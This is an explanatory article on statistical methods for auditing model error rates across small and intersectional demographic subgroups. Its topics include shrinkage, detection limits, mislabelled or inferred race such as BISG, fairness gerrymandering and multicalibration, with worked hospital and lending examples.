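Simple shrinkage ignores what groups have in common. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that uses those similarities. It fits a regression that predicts the measured rate for each subgroup, such as Hispanic women over 80, from race, age, sex and other features, such as the average number of past hospital visits. Each subgroup also has its own term, so the regression can depart from the general pattern when the data support it.

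The regression gives more weight to subgroups with smaller standard errors and penalises large coefficients. With no penalty it returns the original rates, and with a very large penalty it gives every subgroup the same rate. The researchers choose the penalty by repeatedly fitting the regression on part of the data and testing it on the rest. An auditor could apply the same idea to granular groups by including one term for "Asian" and another for "Korean". The estimate for Korean patients would then stay close to the Asian rate unless there was good evidence of a difference.

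Herlihy and colleagues tested the method on samples of 5,000 drawn from 73,988 hospital admissions of patients with diabetes, treating the results for the full set as the true values. They divided each sample into 32 subgroups, nearly half of which had fewer than 25 patients. The regression was substantially more accurate than measuring each subgroup separately, especially for the small ones. Its confidence intervals were up to 20 per cent narrower and still contained the true value about as often as they should. Simpler shrinkage methods were almost as accurate, but the researchers knew of no standard way to calculate confidence intervals for them.

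*SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) extends this work to several organisations that use the same model. Each organisation shares only summary results for its groups, and the method uses all the shared results to improve each estimate. In one test, the researchers trained an income model on Californians and evaluated it in 49 other states and Puerto Rico, by race, sex and age. With a tenth of the data, the method typically halved the error of the separate estimates, and it improved them in all but two places. In a speech recognition test with groups based on age and sex, it reduced the error by a factor of 2 to 3.5.

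In a granular audit, a hospital could shrink its Korean estimate towards results for Korean patients elsewhere instead of towards its own Asian average. That would reduce noise without assuming that Korean patients resemble other Asian patients. But it would assume that Korean patients are similar across hospitals, and results for Vietnamese patients were quite different in the two Californian heart-risk studies.

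### When shrinkage hides a real outlier

Pooling groups reduces noise but increases masking, and shrinkage is a partial form of pooling. If the true FNR for Cuban patients were 45 per cent, the formula above would give an estimate of about 33 per cent on average, so most of the 15-point gap would disappear from the estimate. Khodak and colleagues warn that their own method is biased towards finding less disparity and could make a model look fairer than it is.

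*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measured this trade-off in simulated drug trials, where researchers face the same problem with subgroups of patients. In one scenario, each trial had 1,000 patients in 25 overlapping subgroups, and the drug worked in every subgroup except one. That subgroup had the worst estimated effect in 51 per cent of trials without shrinkage and in 63 to 67 per cent with it, because with shrinkage fewer small subgroups looked worse by chance.

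But the shrunken estimates understated how different the subgroup was. They typically implied that the drug reduced the event rate by 9 to 21 per cent in that subgroup, when it had no effect. The 95 per cent intervals contained the true effect in only 73 to 93 per cent of trials, depending on the method, compared with 95 per cent without shrinkage.

The comparison reversed when the researchers looked at the subgroup with the worst estimate in each trial. Intervals without shrinkage then contained the true value 81 per cent of the time, compared with 89 to 93 per cent for intervals with shrinkage. An auditor who searches many groups for the worst result should therefore distrust the raw figure, because the search tends to pick groups whose results look worse by chance. If the auditor had good reason to suspect a particular group beforehand, the shrunken figure may be the misleading one.

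The amount of shrinkage also depends on assumptions. In a lymphoma trial that Wolbers and colleagues reanalysed, the raw estimate for low-risk patients was a 17 per cent increase in the rate of progression or death with the newer treatment. The shrunken estimates were reductions of between 11 and 32 per cent. The interval around the raw estimate included all of these figures.

### Reporting a group that is too small to judge

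A test that finds no significant difference may have had too little data. If the measured FNR were 30 per cent for both Cuban patients and Hispanic patients overall, the audit would show no gap, but the true Cuban rate could be anywhere from 17 to 43 per cent. To claim that two rates are practically equal, an auditor should decide how small a difference would be acceptable and show that the whole interval lies within that limit. An interval of 5 points either way would require about 320 people with the outcome.

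Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, recommend reporting the smallest gap that an audit could reliably have detected. In their simulated data on 16 diseases, the largest error-rate gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not significant for any disease. But the smallest age group had so few cases that the audit could reliably detect only gaps of about 33 points or more, so the lack of significance was not evidence that the model worked equally well at every age. The detection limit is only a rough guide, because it depends on the smallest group, and the largest gap may be between two other groups. Several other attributes had gaps that were below their detection limits but still significant for all 16 diseases.

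Herlihy and colleagues found no significant variation in the false negative rate across their diabetes subgroups, but the intervals were so wide that they called the result inconclusive. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a score that counts only the part of a group's gap that sampling noise can't explain. A score of zero means only that the available data can't establish a gap at the chosen confidence level.

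*The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues, 2024) describes two rules for deciding whether to accept a model when the evidence is inconclusive. An "optimist" accepts the model unless the data show that it falls below a minimum standard for some group, while a "pessimist" rejects it unless the data show that it meets the standard for every group. If the standard were an FNR of at most 40 per cent and the model missed 17 of 47 critical outcomes among Cuban patients, the optimist would accept it and the pessimist would reject it. Having less data makes a model more likely to pass under the optimist's rule and less likely to pass under the pessimist's, so only the pessimist's rule gives a hospital a reason to collect more.

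Himmelreich and colleagues object to another solution, which multiplies each gap by the group's share of the population. A 70-point gap for a group with a 1 per cent share would count as 0.7 points. The smallest groups would have almost no protection, and a developer could improve its result by collecting less data about them. New York's 2 per cent rule also depends on a group's share instead of its size, so it could exempt a category with thousands of applicants.

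An audit should instead publish the small group's result with enough detail for readers to judge it. For Cuban patients, with the same hypothetical 17 misses and an overall Hispanic rate of 30 per cent, the entry might be:

| Item | Result |
|---|---|
| Visits and patients | 779 visits by 250 patients |
| Critical outcomes missed | 17 of 47 |
| FNR | 36% |
| 95% interval, ignoring repeat visits | 22% to 50% |
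| FNR after shrinkage | 31% |
| Smallest detectable difference from the Hispanic rate | About 19 points |
| Conclusion | Unresolved |

Publishing the counts also lets other researchers combine them with other results. With two groups of this size, an auditor would need about six times as many visits from each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between FNRs of 20 and 30 per cent. One hospital might take decades to record that many, but several hospitals using the same score and detailed categories could get there much sooner by pooling their counts.

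## Finer labels that are missing, inferred or wrong

If the records don't show which patients are Korean, an auditor can't tell whether a model fails them, however many visits the records cover. Missing or wrong labels change only the gap an auditor can measure, because they don't affect how well the model works for anyone. Missing labels can completely hide a gap between granular groups, and random mistakes in the labels make it look smaller. Labels inferred from names and addresses can make it look smaller or larger.

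### Why records lack reliable labels

Some forms offer no detailed option, and some people decline to answer or choose only the broad category. Staff may also fill in the answer themselves. *De-Biasing the Bias* (Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues, 2024) describes all of these problems in American health records and notes that the missing answers are often not random. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) reports that health plans lack race data for most members, partly because collecting it is expensive and partly because people fear discrimination.

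Labels can also be missing because the law restricts their collection. American lenders must not discriminate by race, but they generally may not ask applicants for credit cards and car loans what race they are. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) mentions a narrow exception that lets a lender invite applicants to volunteer their race if it uses the answers only to check its own compliance.

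### What EU law allows

European data protection law treats racial or ethnic origin as sensitive and restricts its use. The EU's AI Act originally made an exception for bias testing, but only for providers (the companies that develop a system or put it on the market) of "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) extended this exception to providers of other AI systems and models, and to deployers (the organisations that use a system). The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

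The new rule is the EU AI Act's *Article 4a*. It permits the use of sensitive data only when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The organisation must also:

- establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough
- limit reuse of the data and protect it with up-to-date security, including pseudonyms
- control and document who has access
- keep the data from other parties
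- delete the data after correcting the bias, or at the end of the retention period if that comes sooner
- record why it needed the data

Article 4a doesn't specify how detailed an ethnic label may be. A hospital could argue that it needs to know who is Korean because it can't detect a gap between Korean and Indian patients if both are labelled "Asian". But the hospital couldn't share individual patients' labels with other hospitals to build a larger sample, and it might have to ask patients for their ethnicity again for a later audit. The article doesn't require deployers to test for bias, and it doesn't require testing of systems that aren't high-risk.

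Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* reports that in January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked legislators to keep such processing of sensitive data strictly necessary and clearly limited. The final text keeps the words "strictly necessary". The digital rights group EDRi still objects. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) lists sensitive data among the areas where the amendment weakens or complicates safeguards.

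### When some people have no label

Suppose 1,000 Asian patients needed a hospital bed, and 390 of them answered only "Asian", the same share as in the Boston visits. Of the other 610, 60 answered "Korean", and the software missed 24 of those, or 40 per cent. That rate covers only the Korean patients who gave a detailed answer. If recent immigrants answer "Korean" more often than people born in the United States, and the software does worse for patients who speak little English, the rate for all Korean patients is below 40 per cent.

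The auditor can still set limits. If 40 of the 390 patients without a detailed label are Korean, which is about what the labelled patients' mix implies, there are 100 Korean patients in total. At best, the software missed none of the extra 40, and at worst it missed all of them. In general, if a share *s* of the group has labels and *r* is the FNR among those people, then

$$s\,r \;\le\; \text{FNR for the whole group} \;\le\; s\,r + (1-s)$$

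Here *s* is 0.6 and *r* is 0.4, so the FNR for all Korean patients is between 24 and 64 per cent. The limits are 40 points apart because 40 per cent of the group has no label. Adding more patients wouldn't narrow this range if the same share of labels were missing.

Stronger assumptions give narrower results:

| Assumption about the 40 unlabelled Korean patients | FNR for all Korean patients |
|---|---|
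| The software missed anywhere from none to all of them | 24% to 64% |
| Their FNR is within 10 points of the labelled Korean patients' | 36% to 44% |
| Their FNR is 25%, the same as for everyone who answered only "Asian" | 34% |
| Their FNR is the same as the labelled Korean patients' | 40% |

Auditors who drop people without labels make the last assumption, usually without stating it. The first three rows also depend on the estimate that 40 of the unlabelled patients are Korean. Without such an estimate, the limits can be almost useless, as they are for small groups in New York's hiring audits.

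The hospital knows which of the 390 patients the software missed, so it can compare their FNR with that of the 610 who gave a detailed answer. A large difference would suggest that the labelled patients aren't typical, but a small one would be only weak evidence that they are, because differences in opposite directions could cancel out. Movva and colleagues found no clear link between giving a detailed answer and a patient's insurance or how they arrived, but patients who match on both can still differ in language or country of birth.

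### When the label is wrong

Now suppose that every patient has a detailed label, but staff guessed some of them from patients' names or accents. Among Asian patients who needed a bed, 70 per cent of those recorded as Korean are actually Korean, and so are 10 per cent of those recorded as something else. The software's true FNR is 40 per cent for Korean patients and 20 per cent for other Asian patients.

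The auditor measures an FNR of 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 20, or 34 per cent, for patients recorded as Korean. For the others, the measured figure is 0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 20, or 22 per cent. The true gap of 20 points appears as 12. In general,

$$\text{measured gap} = \text{true gap} \times \big[P(\text{Korean} \mid \text{recorded Korean}) - P(\text{Korean} \mid \text{recorded other})\big]$$

The term in brackets is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. If the hospital asks a sample of patients about their background, it can estimate both percentages and divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the true gap. Dividing also magnifies the sampling error, so the audit would need roughly 2.8 times as many people to detect the same true gap.

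Mislabelling distorts results for small groups more than for large ones. Each column of the next table describes 1,000 Asian patients who needed a bed. Staff correctly record 90 per cent of the Korean patients as Korean and wrongly record 2 per cent of the others as Korean.

| | Half are Korean | 4% are Korean |
|---|---|---|
| Korean patients | 500 | 40 |
| Korean patients recorded as Korean | 450 | 36 |
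| Other patients recorded as Korean | 10 | 19 |
| Share of "Korean" records that are correct | 98% | 65% |
| A true gap of 20 points appears as | 18 points | 13 points |

The staff are equally careful in both columns. But when only 4 per cent of the patients are Korean, a third of those recorded as Korean are not Korean, because there are so many other patients who can be mislabelled. Records that are accurate enough for an audit by broad group may therefore be too inaccurate for an audit by finer group.

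The formula also assumes that, within each true group, mistakes in the label are unrelated to the model's mistakes. Suppose half of 100 Korean patients speak little English. The software misses 30 of these 50 and 10 of the 50 who speak English fluently, so its FNR is 40 per cent for Korean patients, compared with 20 per cent for the other 900 Asian patients.

If staff write "Korean" only for the patients who speak little English, they mislabel 50 people, and the measured FNR is 60 per cent for Korean patients and 20 per cent for everyone else. The measured gap is 40 points, twice the true gap. If staff write "Korean" only for the fluent patients, who can tell them they are Korean, they also mislabel 50 people, but the measured FNRs are 20 and 22 per cent, and Korean patients appear to do slightly better than the rest.

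Here the correction would move the estimate further from the truth. The term in brackets is about 0.95 in both cases, so the auditor would adjust the 40-point gap to 42. To find the problem, the hospital would have to compare the software's errors for correctly and incorrectly labelled patients, which requires a larger sample of people with verified labels.

### Inferring race from a surname and an address

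When nobody has recorded race, American auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). This method starts with census figures on the racial mix of people with a given surname, then adjusts them for where the person lives:

$$P(\text{group} \mid \text{surname, area}) \;\propto\; P(\text{group} \mid \text{surname}) \times P(\text{area} \mid \text{group})$$

Suppose 40 per cent of people with a certain surname are Asian and 60 per cent are White, and an Asian American is three times as likely as a White American to live in a certain neighbourhood. The weights are 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for Asian and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for White, so someone with that surname in that neighbourhood has a 67 per cent chance (1.2/1.8) of being Asian.

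American regulators relied partly on BISG estimates in a case over car loans to minority borrowers, which Ally Bank settled for $98 million.

BISG separates the largest broad groups well. Wastvedt and colleagues cite AUROCs from earlier research of 0.95 for Hispanic people, 0.94 for Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and 0.93 for both Black and White people. The AUROC is only 0.77 for multiracial people and 0.61 for American Indians and Alaska Natives, the latter not far above the 0.5 expected by chance.

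However, the method returns only these six groups, one of which combines Asian Americans with Pacific Islanders, so it can't reveal a gap between Korean and Indian patients.

Differences between subgroups also undermine BISG itself, which assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race. This is unlikely to hold within the Asian category, because Vietnamese Americans share distinctive surnames and tend to live in particular neighbourhoods.

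An auditor could use the same arithmetic to produce probabilities for granular groups if they knew what share of people with each surname were Korean or Vietnamese. Researchers have compiled surname lists for several Asian populations, but some names identify a group much better than others. Nguyen is a strong sign of Vietnamese origin, while people named Lee may be Korean, Chinese, White or Black. Lists also miss many people who changed their name at marriage or whose adoptive parents belong to another group.

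A list's accuracy also depends on where the auditor uses it. Suppose a list correctly identifies 70 per cent of Korean patients and wrongly flags 2 per cent of other Asian patients as Korean. If a fifth of a hospital's Asian patients are Korean, 90 per cent of the people it flags are Korean. If only 4 per cent are Korean, that share falls to 59 per cent. An auditor therefore can't assume that an accuracy figure from Los Angeles applies in Boston.

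### What happens when a probability becomes a label

An auditor with BISG probabilities can give each person the most likely label, or count someone with a 67 per cent probability of being Asian as 0.67 of an Asian person. Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches using invented loan applications from two neighbourhoods. In the high-income neighbourhood, 70 of 100 applicants belong to group A and 30 to group B, and in the low-income neighbourhood the numbers are reversed. An auditor who assigns the most likely label based on address puts everyone in the high-income neighbourhood in group A and everyone in the low-income neighbourhood in group B.

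If the lender approves everyone in the high-income neighbourhood and nobody in the other, the true approval rates are 70 per cent for group A and 30 per cent for group B. With single labels, the rates appear to be 100 and 0 per cent. In a second example, the lender approves group B more often than group A within each neighbourhood, but still approves far more people in the richer one. The table's figures for probabilities follow from the paper's numbers.

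| | True gap | Gap with single labels | Gap with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval depends only on the neighbourhood | 40 points | 100 points | 40 points |
| Group B does better than its neighbours | 10 points | 46 points | 18 points |

Using probabilities gives the correct gap in the first example because neighbours have the same chance of approval whatever their race. In the second example, it overstates the gap because neighbours' chances differ by race. It would understate the gap if members of group A were approved more often than their neighbours.

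Chen and colleagues examined about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had stated their race. They inferred race from the address alone and compared the results with what applicants had stated. Assigning each applicant a single race overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while using the probability of each race understated them.

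Raising the minimum probability for assigning a label from 50 to 90 per cent increased the share of applicants without one from 6.5 to 63 per cent and made the overstatement larger. The Black applicants who still had a label lived in heavily Black areas, where Black applicants were approved less often than elsewhere. At 50 per cent, two biases happened to offset each other in these data, so the smaller error isn't a reason to prefer that cut-off.

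Kurbucz (2026), in *Coarsening Latent-Class Probabilities*, examined how simplifying the probabilities of group membership affects the confidence interval. In simulations with 8,000 people in four groups, he estimated differences in an outcome between groups from accurate probabilities, then from versions simplified in several ways. The table gives results for the comparison that was hardest to estimate.

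| What the analyst used | Width of the 95% interval, compared with full probabilities | How often it contained the true value |
|---|---|---|
| Full probabilities | 100% | 95% |
| Probabilities rounded to the nearest 0.2 | 93% | 91% |
| Only the two most likely groups | 83% | 68% |
| A label only if its probability passed 60% | 82% | 53% |
| The most likely label for everyone | 61% | 1% |

Single labels made the result look more precise but moved it away from the true value. A larger sample would make this worse by narrowing the interval around the wrong value.

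Kurbucz also tested the approach on 464,700 registered voters in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, where the voter file includes self-reported race. He inferred race from surnames and estimated, in standard deviations, how much less often each group voted than White people in the same precinct.

| | Self-reported race | Surname probabilities | Most likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic | −0.551 | −0.520 | −0.454 |
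| Asian | −0.525 | −0.524 | −0.428 |
| Black | −0.076 | −0.011 | −0.040 |

For Hispanic and Asian voters, using probabilities recovered almost the whole gap, while using single labels understated it by about a fifth. For Black voters, the gap was small and both methods understated it, with probabilities understating it more.

Single labels understated the gaps in turnout but overstated those in mortgage approval. A likely reason is that addresses are related to income as well as race, and income affects whether a lender approves a loan. Surnames barely improved predictions of turnout once race and precinct were known. An auditor who infers hospital patients' race from their addresses may also overstate gaps, because neighbourhoods differ in health and access to care.

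Keeping the probabilities doesn't solve that problem. In another test, on census records of 30,162 people, Kurbucz inferred race from features such as occupation and measured racial gaps in income. For one combination of these gaps, the estimate from the probabilities was −0.584, while the true figure was −0.079. Occupation affects income directly, so the method counted some of its effect as an effect of race.

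Assigning each person only the most likely label affects small groups most. If Korean people are a minority among people with every surname in every neighbourhood, no one is labelled "Korean", and the group disappears from the audit. Kurbucz cites Dong and colleagues, who found that a commercial voter file undercounted African American voters by 28.2 percentage points and attributed 11.9 of those points to the use of the most likely label.

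### Error rates from inferred groups

Chen and colleagues studied approval rates, which don't depend on whether a decision was correct. Wastvedt and colleagues extended the method to error rates. To estimate a group's false negative rate, they add up the probabilities of belonging to that group for the people the model missed, then divide by the sum of those probabilities for everyone with the outcome. The estimate is reliable if the probabilities are right on average both for the people the model missed and for those it caught.

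A small error in the average estimated probability of group membership can badly distort the estimate for a small group. Suppose a model misses 20 per cent of all patients with the outcome, and the estimated FNR for Korean patients is also 20 per cent. Suppose also that the estimated probability of being Korean is on average 1 percentage point too high among the patients the model missed and 1 point too low among those it caught. If Korean patients are 4 per cent of everyone with the outcome, the formula from Wastvedt and colleagues implies that their true FNR is 12 per cent. If they were half of everyone with the outcome, the estimate would be wrong by only about 0.6 percentage points.

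Wastvedt and colleagues recommend repeating the calculation with a range of plausible errors in the inferred race. They tried this on a model of osteoporosis risk among women in Medicare, the American health insurance programme for older people, with 100,000 records in the test set. If errors in the inferred race were unrelated to the model's errors, some differences in the false positive rate remained even when the average probabilities were off by a fifth. If the two kinds of error were perfectly correlated, the ranges of possible false positive rates for all four groups overlapped.

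The researchers consider the unrelated case more realistic because they see no reason for osteoporosis to be linked to having a surname that is unusual for one's group. That seems plausible, but a woman who lives far from others of her ethnic background might differ from them in diet or in access to a doctor who speaks her language. Asian American and Pacific Islander women are missing from the results because the calculation also requires each group's osteoporosis rate, and the researchers couldn't find an accurate one for them.

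### Bounds from two separate datasets

An auditor can also report every gap that fits the data rather than choose between assumptions. Kallus and colleagues consider an auditor with two datasets. One contains the model's decisions and people's surnames or addresses, and the other contains race and the same surnames or addresses, but nothing links individuals across the two. They prove that the auditor can generally determine only a range for the gap between groups, even with unlimited data.

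Within a single area, the Duncan–Davis limits give the range of possible approval rates for a group. If a lender approves 60 per cent of applicants in an area where 30 per cent of applicants are Asian, the Asian approval rate could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent. If 90 per cent are Asian, the rate must be between 56 and 67 per cent. Kallus and colleagues combine the limits across all areas or surnames to find the smallest and largest possible gap between groups.

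The estimate from probabilities is a single point inside this range. It is correct if people with the same surname and address have the same average results regardless of race, but the two datasets aren't enough to confirm that.

Kallus and colleagues tested the method on 14,903 mortgage applications, using county and income to infer race. Every range it produced contained both the true gap in approval rates and zero, so the data couldn't show whether White applicants had an advantage.

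Better clues to patients' race gave a clearer answer about performance gaps in a test with 4,891 patients taking warfarin, a blood thinner whose ideal dose varies greatly between people. The researchers tested a model that recommended a high or low dose, and they inferred race from two genes that affect the right dose. Among patients who needed a high dose, the model was less likely to recommend it to Asian patients than to others, and this held across the whole range of possible gaps. When the researchers also used patients' other medications to infer race, they established that the model was more likely to correctly recommend the high dose to Black patients than to everyone else, but the comparison between Black and White patients remained unclear.

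For granular groups, the range is narrower when the available information separates them well. Genes that distinguish Asian patients from White patients may not distinguish Korean patients from Chinese patients. Surnames would give a fairly narrow range for Vietnamese patients but a wide one for Filipino patients, many of whom have Spanish surnames.

### Using surnames to decide whom to ask

An auditor can use a surname list to find people and then ask them about their background, instead of inferring it from their surnames alone. Suppose a hospital has 10,000 Asian patients without detailed labels, of whom 400 are Korean. The list described earlier, which catches 70 per cent of Korean patients and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the others, would flag 472 people. If all of them answered, the hospital would find 280 Korean patients. A random sample of the same size would contain about 19.

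The hospital would also need to survey some of the 9,528 people whom the list didn't flag, because the software's error rates may be different for Korean patients without typical Korean surnames. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 13 Korean patients, each representing roughly 10 people in the final estimate. Thirteen patients are too few for a precise result, but if the hospital left them out, it would be assuming that the software works equally well for Korean patients with and without typical surnames.

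Some people won't answer, so the limits for missing labels still apply. If 80 per cent of Korean patients answered, those limits would be 20 points apart, half as far as in the earlier example.

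## Other ways to choose the groups: intersections, context and algorithmic search

An auditor who splits "Asian" into Korean, Indian and Chinese patients could also divide the test set by age, first language, insurance or the machine that took the X-ray. Each division averages over differences that another would reveal. Splitting also has no natural stopping point. Korean patients include recent immigrants and people born in Boston, and some of the immigrants speak English well while others don't. If the auditor keeps splitting, every group eventually contains one person, and any model that catches some people and misses others then has an FNR gap of 100 percentage points.

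A large gap can't by itself justify a choice of groups. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme case in which anyone could accuse an imperfect model of being unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Nobody can define that group without first seeing the errors. The auditor needs a reason for choosing a group that doesn't depend on the errors.

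### Categories that suit the system

Hanna and colleagues argue that the choice of groups should depend on the system and the harm in question. They want researchers to justify their racial categories for each use, rather than adopt whatever the dataset contains, and to collect more than one measure of race where possible. For example, the race people select on a form may suit a study of disease rates, while the race others assign to them may suit a study of discrimination. By the same logic, an auditor might group people by skin tone for a camera and by first language for a speech recogniser.

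Finer or more elaborate measures aren't always more informative. Hanna and colleagues cite research by Howell and Emerson, who compared how well five measures of race predicted social inequality. A simple five-category measure of self-identified race explained more of the variation in income, housing and health than the alternatives.

There is also a good argument for keeping categories fixed. If every auditor chose different groups, nobody could compare two models or follow one model over several years, and a developer could pick the groups that made its product look best. Enforcing civil rights laws also depends on stable categories, and *Racial categories in machine learning* (Benthall and Haynes, 2018) notes that the US census tracks race partly for this purpose. But American law protects national origin as well as race, so it doesn't require categories as broad as "Asian".

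Nested categories largely meet both needs. The counts for Korean, Indian and other Asian patients add up to the count for "Asian", so an auditor with granular labels can also report the standard figure. Groups based on skin tone or language cut across racial categories, so an auditor who wants results for both has to record both kinds of label.

### Fair by race and by sex, but not by both

Masking can also occur when groups overlap. In an example from Kearns and colleagues, a system approves every Black man and every White woman and rejects everyone else. If the four combinations are equally common, the approval rates are:

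| | Men | Women | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Separate audits by race and by sex can both find no gap even if the system rejects every Black woman. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering. This example is artificial, but the same researchers found milder versions in four real datasets. *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018) reports that models trained to be fair on single attributes were still substantially unfair to some groups defined by combinations of attributes.

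Checking every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten yes-or-no attributes, a group can be defined by requiring a "yes", requiring a "no" or ignoring each one, which gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible groups. Kearns and colleagues therefore turn the audit into a prediction problem. To audit the FPR, they take the people without the outcome and train a second model, using only protected attributes such as race and sex, to pick out those whom the system flagged unusually often or rarely. If the second model succeeds, the people it picks out are a group with an unusual FPR. In the approval example, neither race nor sex alone predicts the decisions, but together they predict every one.

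To rank the groups, Kearns and colleagues use the formula

$$\text{unfairness} = \text{group's share} \times |\text{group's rate} - \text{overall rate}|$$

Black women make up 25 per cent of the applicants and their approval rate is 50 points below the overall rate, so their unfairness score is 12.5 points. The researchers weight by share because nobody can reliably measure the rate in a tiny group. Himmelreich and colleagues object to this kind of weighting, and the Boston data illustrate their concern. Korean patients made about 0.2 per cent of the visits, so their score could never exceed 0.2 points, however badly the model performed for them. An audit that allowed scores of up to 1 point would never flag a problem for them.

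Kearns and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions in computer science, no fast method can always find an unfairly treated group when one exists, even if the groups are simple combinations of attributes. Ordinary learning methods often find such groups in practice, but a failed search doesn't prove that a system is fair.

The researchers also tried to remove the unfairness from a model that predicted which of 1,994 American communities had high rates of violent crime. The 18 protected attributes were mostly about race. The model was wrong about 12 per cent of the time when they allowed 2.5 points of unfairness, and 21 per cent of the time when they allowed none. A model that always predicted a low crime rate would have been wrong 30 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that the method can work, but it concerned communities rather than individuals, and the researchers measured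 the results on the training data.

### Calibration for many groups at once

Equal error rates are a poor target when groups differ in risk. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, instead extend calibration to a large collection of overlapping groups. A score is multicalibrated if, for every group *S* in the collection and every score *v*,

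$$|\text{average outcome among members of } S \text{ with score } v \;-\; v| \le \alpha$$

Here *α* is the permitted error, and the full definition makes an allowance for scores that very few members of a group receive.

The training algorithm looks for a group that breaks this rule, corrects its scores and looks again. Suppose 1,000 patients have a score of 30 per cent, and 300 of them have the outcome. The score is accurate for the 1,000 as a whole, but 200 of them are over 70 and live alone, and half of these have the outcome. The algorithm raises their score to 50 per cent. Among the other 800, the actual risk is 25 per cent, so a later round lowers their score. Raising the score of the 200 patients adds them to those who already had a score of 50 per cent, which may leave another group miscalibrated, so the algorithm has to recheck every group.

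The process ends because each correction brings the scores closer to the true risks. For the same reason, multicalibration barely reduces overall accuracy, unlike equalizing the crime model's error rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of Tay-Sachs, a genetic disease that is much more common among Ashkenazi Jews than in the general population. A multicalibrated score would have to be accurate for Ashkenazi Jews and for everyone else, even if this led to more false positives among Ashkenazi Jews.

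Small groups are a problem here too, because the guarantee covers only groups above a chosen minimum share of the population. The researchers estimate that the algorithm needs more training data as that minimum falls. Lowering it from 5 per cent to 0.2 per cent would multiply the estimated data requirement by 125.

The number of cases needed also grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the permitted error takes about eight times as many (Okoroafor, 2026, *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*). Okoroafor proves that when the groups are too numerous to list, checking a finished score can take more computation than training a multicalibrated one. This matters for regulators, who usually check scores that somebody else trained. They could check a stricter version of multicalibration more easily, or limit the audit to a short list of groups.

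In practice, the lists of groups have been short. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) reports that the developers of PMCBoost, a leading method, tested it with at most three attributes (race or ethnicity, gender and type of insurance). Combining these gave about 14 to 28 groups, far fewer than the theory allows.

Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025), in *MCGrad*, argue that companies have rarely adopted multicalibration, partly because their staff struggle to specify the groups. Their method, which Meta uses in hundreds of models, needs only a list of features, such as age and country. It trains decision trees on those features and the current score, uses the trees to correct the score, and repeats until the predictions stop improving on held-out data. The method reduced the average prediction loss in 88.7 per cent of more than 120 models at Meta. But the stopping rule also uses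 an average over everyone, so the method could stop before correcting an error that affects only 0.2 per cent of people.

All these methods depend on recorded attributes. A hospital that records preferred language but not ethnicity could still include Korean speakers as a group in multicalibration, but a Korean patient who speaks English to the staff would have no specific protection. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration's guarantee may mean little if the attributes are too limited to identify the people a model misjudges, and that it doesn't correct for biased data.

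### Letting an algorithm find the groups

Subgroup discovery can form groups without recorded attributes. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* applies it to the enlarged-heart model, using a dataset of 223,228 chest X-rays. A separate image model, trained on ordinary pictures, converts each X-ray into a list of numbers that describes its appearance. The method combines these numbers with the diagnostic model's prediction and groups X-rays with similar values into clusters. The researchers set the number of clusters at 15, formed them on one part of the data and measured the diagnostic model's accuracy on a separate 22,281 images.

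Accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across the clusters, compared with 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on recorded attributes such as age, race and other illnesses. The paper concludes that the search exposes larger gaps than a traditional audit. But the clusters depend partly on the model's predictions, and this can create gaps even when the model is sound.

In group A of the earlier example, half the patients have a 60 per cent risk and half have a 10 per cent risk, and a calibrated model flags only the higher-risk half. If an algorithm clusters these patients by prediction, the model flags everyone in the high-risk cluster, so sensitivity there is 100 per cent, specificity (1 − FPR) is zero and accuracy is 60 per cent. In the other cluster the model flags no one, and accuracy is 90 per cent. The audit would show a 30-point gap in accuracy even though every risk estimate is correct.

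The worst of the 15 clusters, A5, looks very similar. The model flagged almost everyone in it, with a sensitivity of 0.98 and a specificity of 0.02, so the accuracy of 0.61 reflects the 61 per cent of images in the cluster that showed an enlarged heart. A5 was also the only cluster with a significantly different AUROC, but its scores were mostly high, which left the model little variation in risk to rank. A9 and A10 also had unusually many positive predictions. The table gives the range of accuracy with and without these clusters.

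| Groups compared | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded attributes | 0.80 | 0.94 | 14 points |
| All 15 clusters | 0.61 | 0.92 | 31 points |
| Without A5 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 16 points |
| Without A5, A9 and A10 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 9 points |

Three clusters account for all of the search's advantage, and one of them accounts for most of it. A fault in the model could also produce too many positive predictions, so this doesn't prove that the model is sound in those clusters. Comparing the average score in A5 with the 61 per cent who had an enlarged heart would help tell the two explanations apart.

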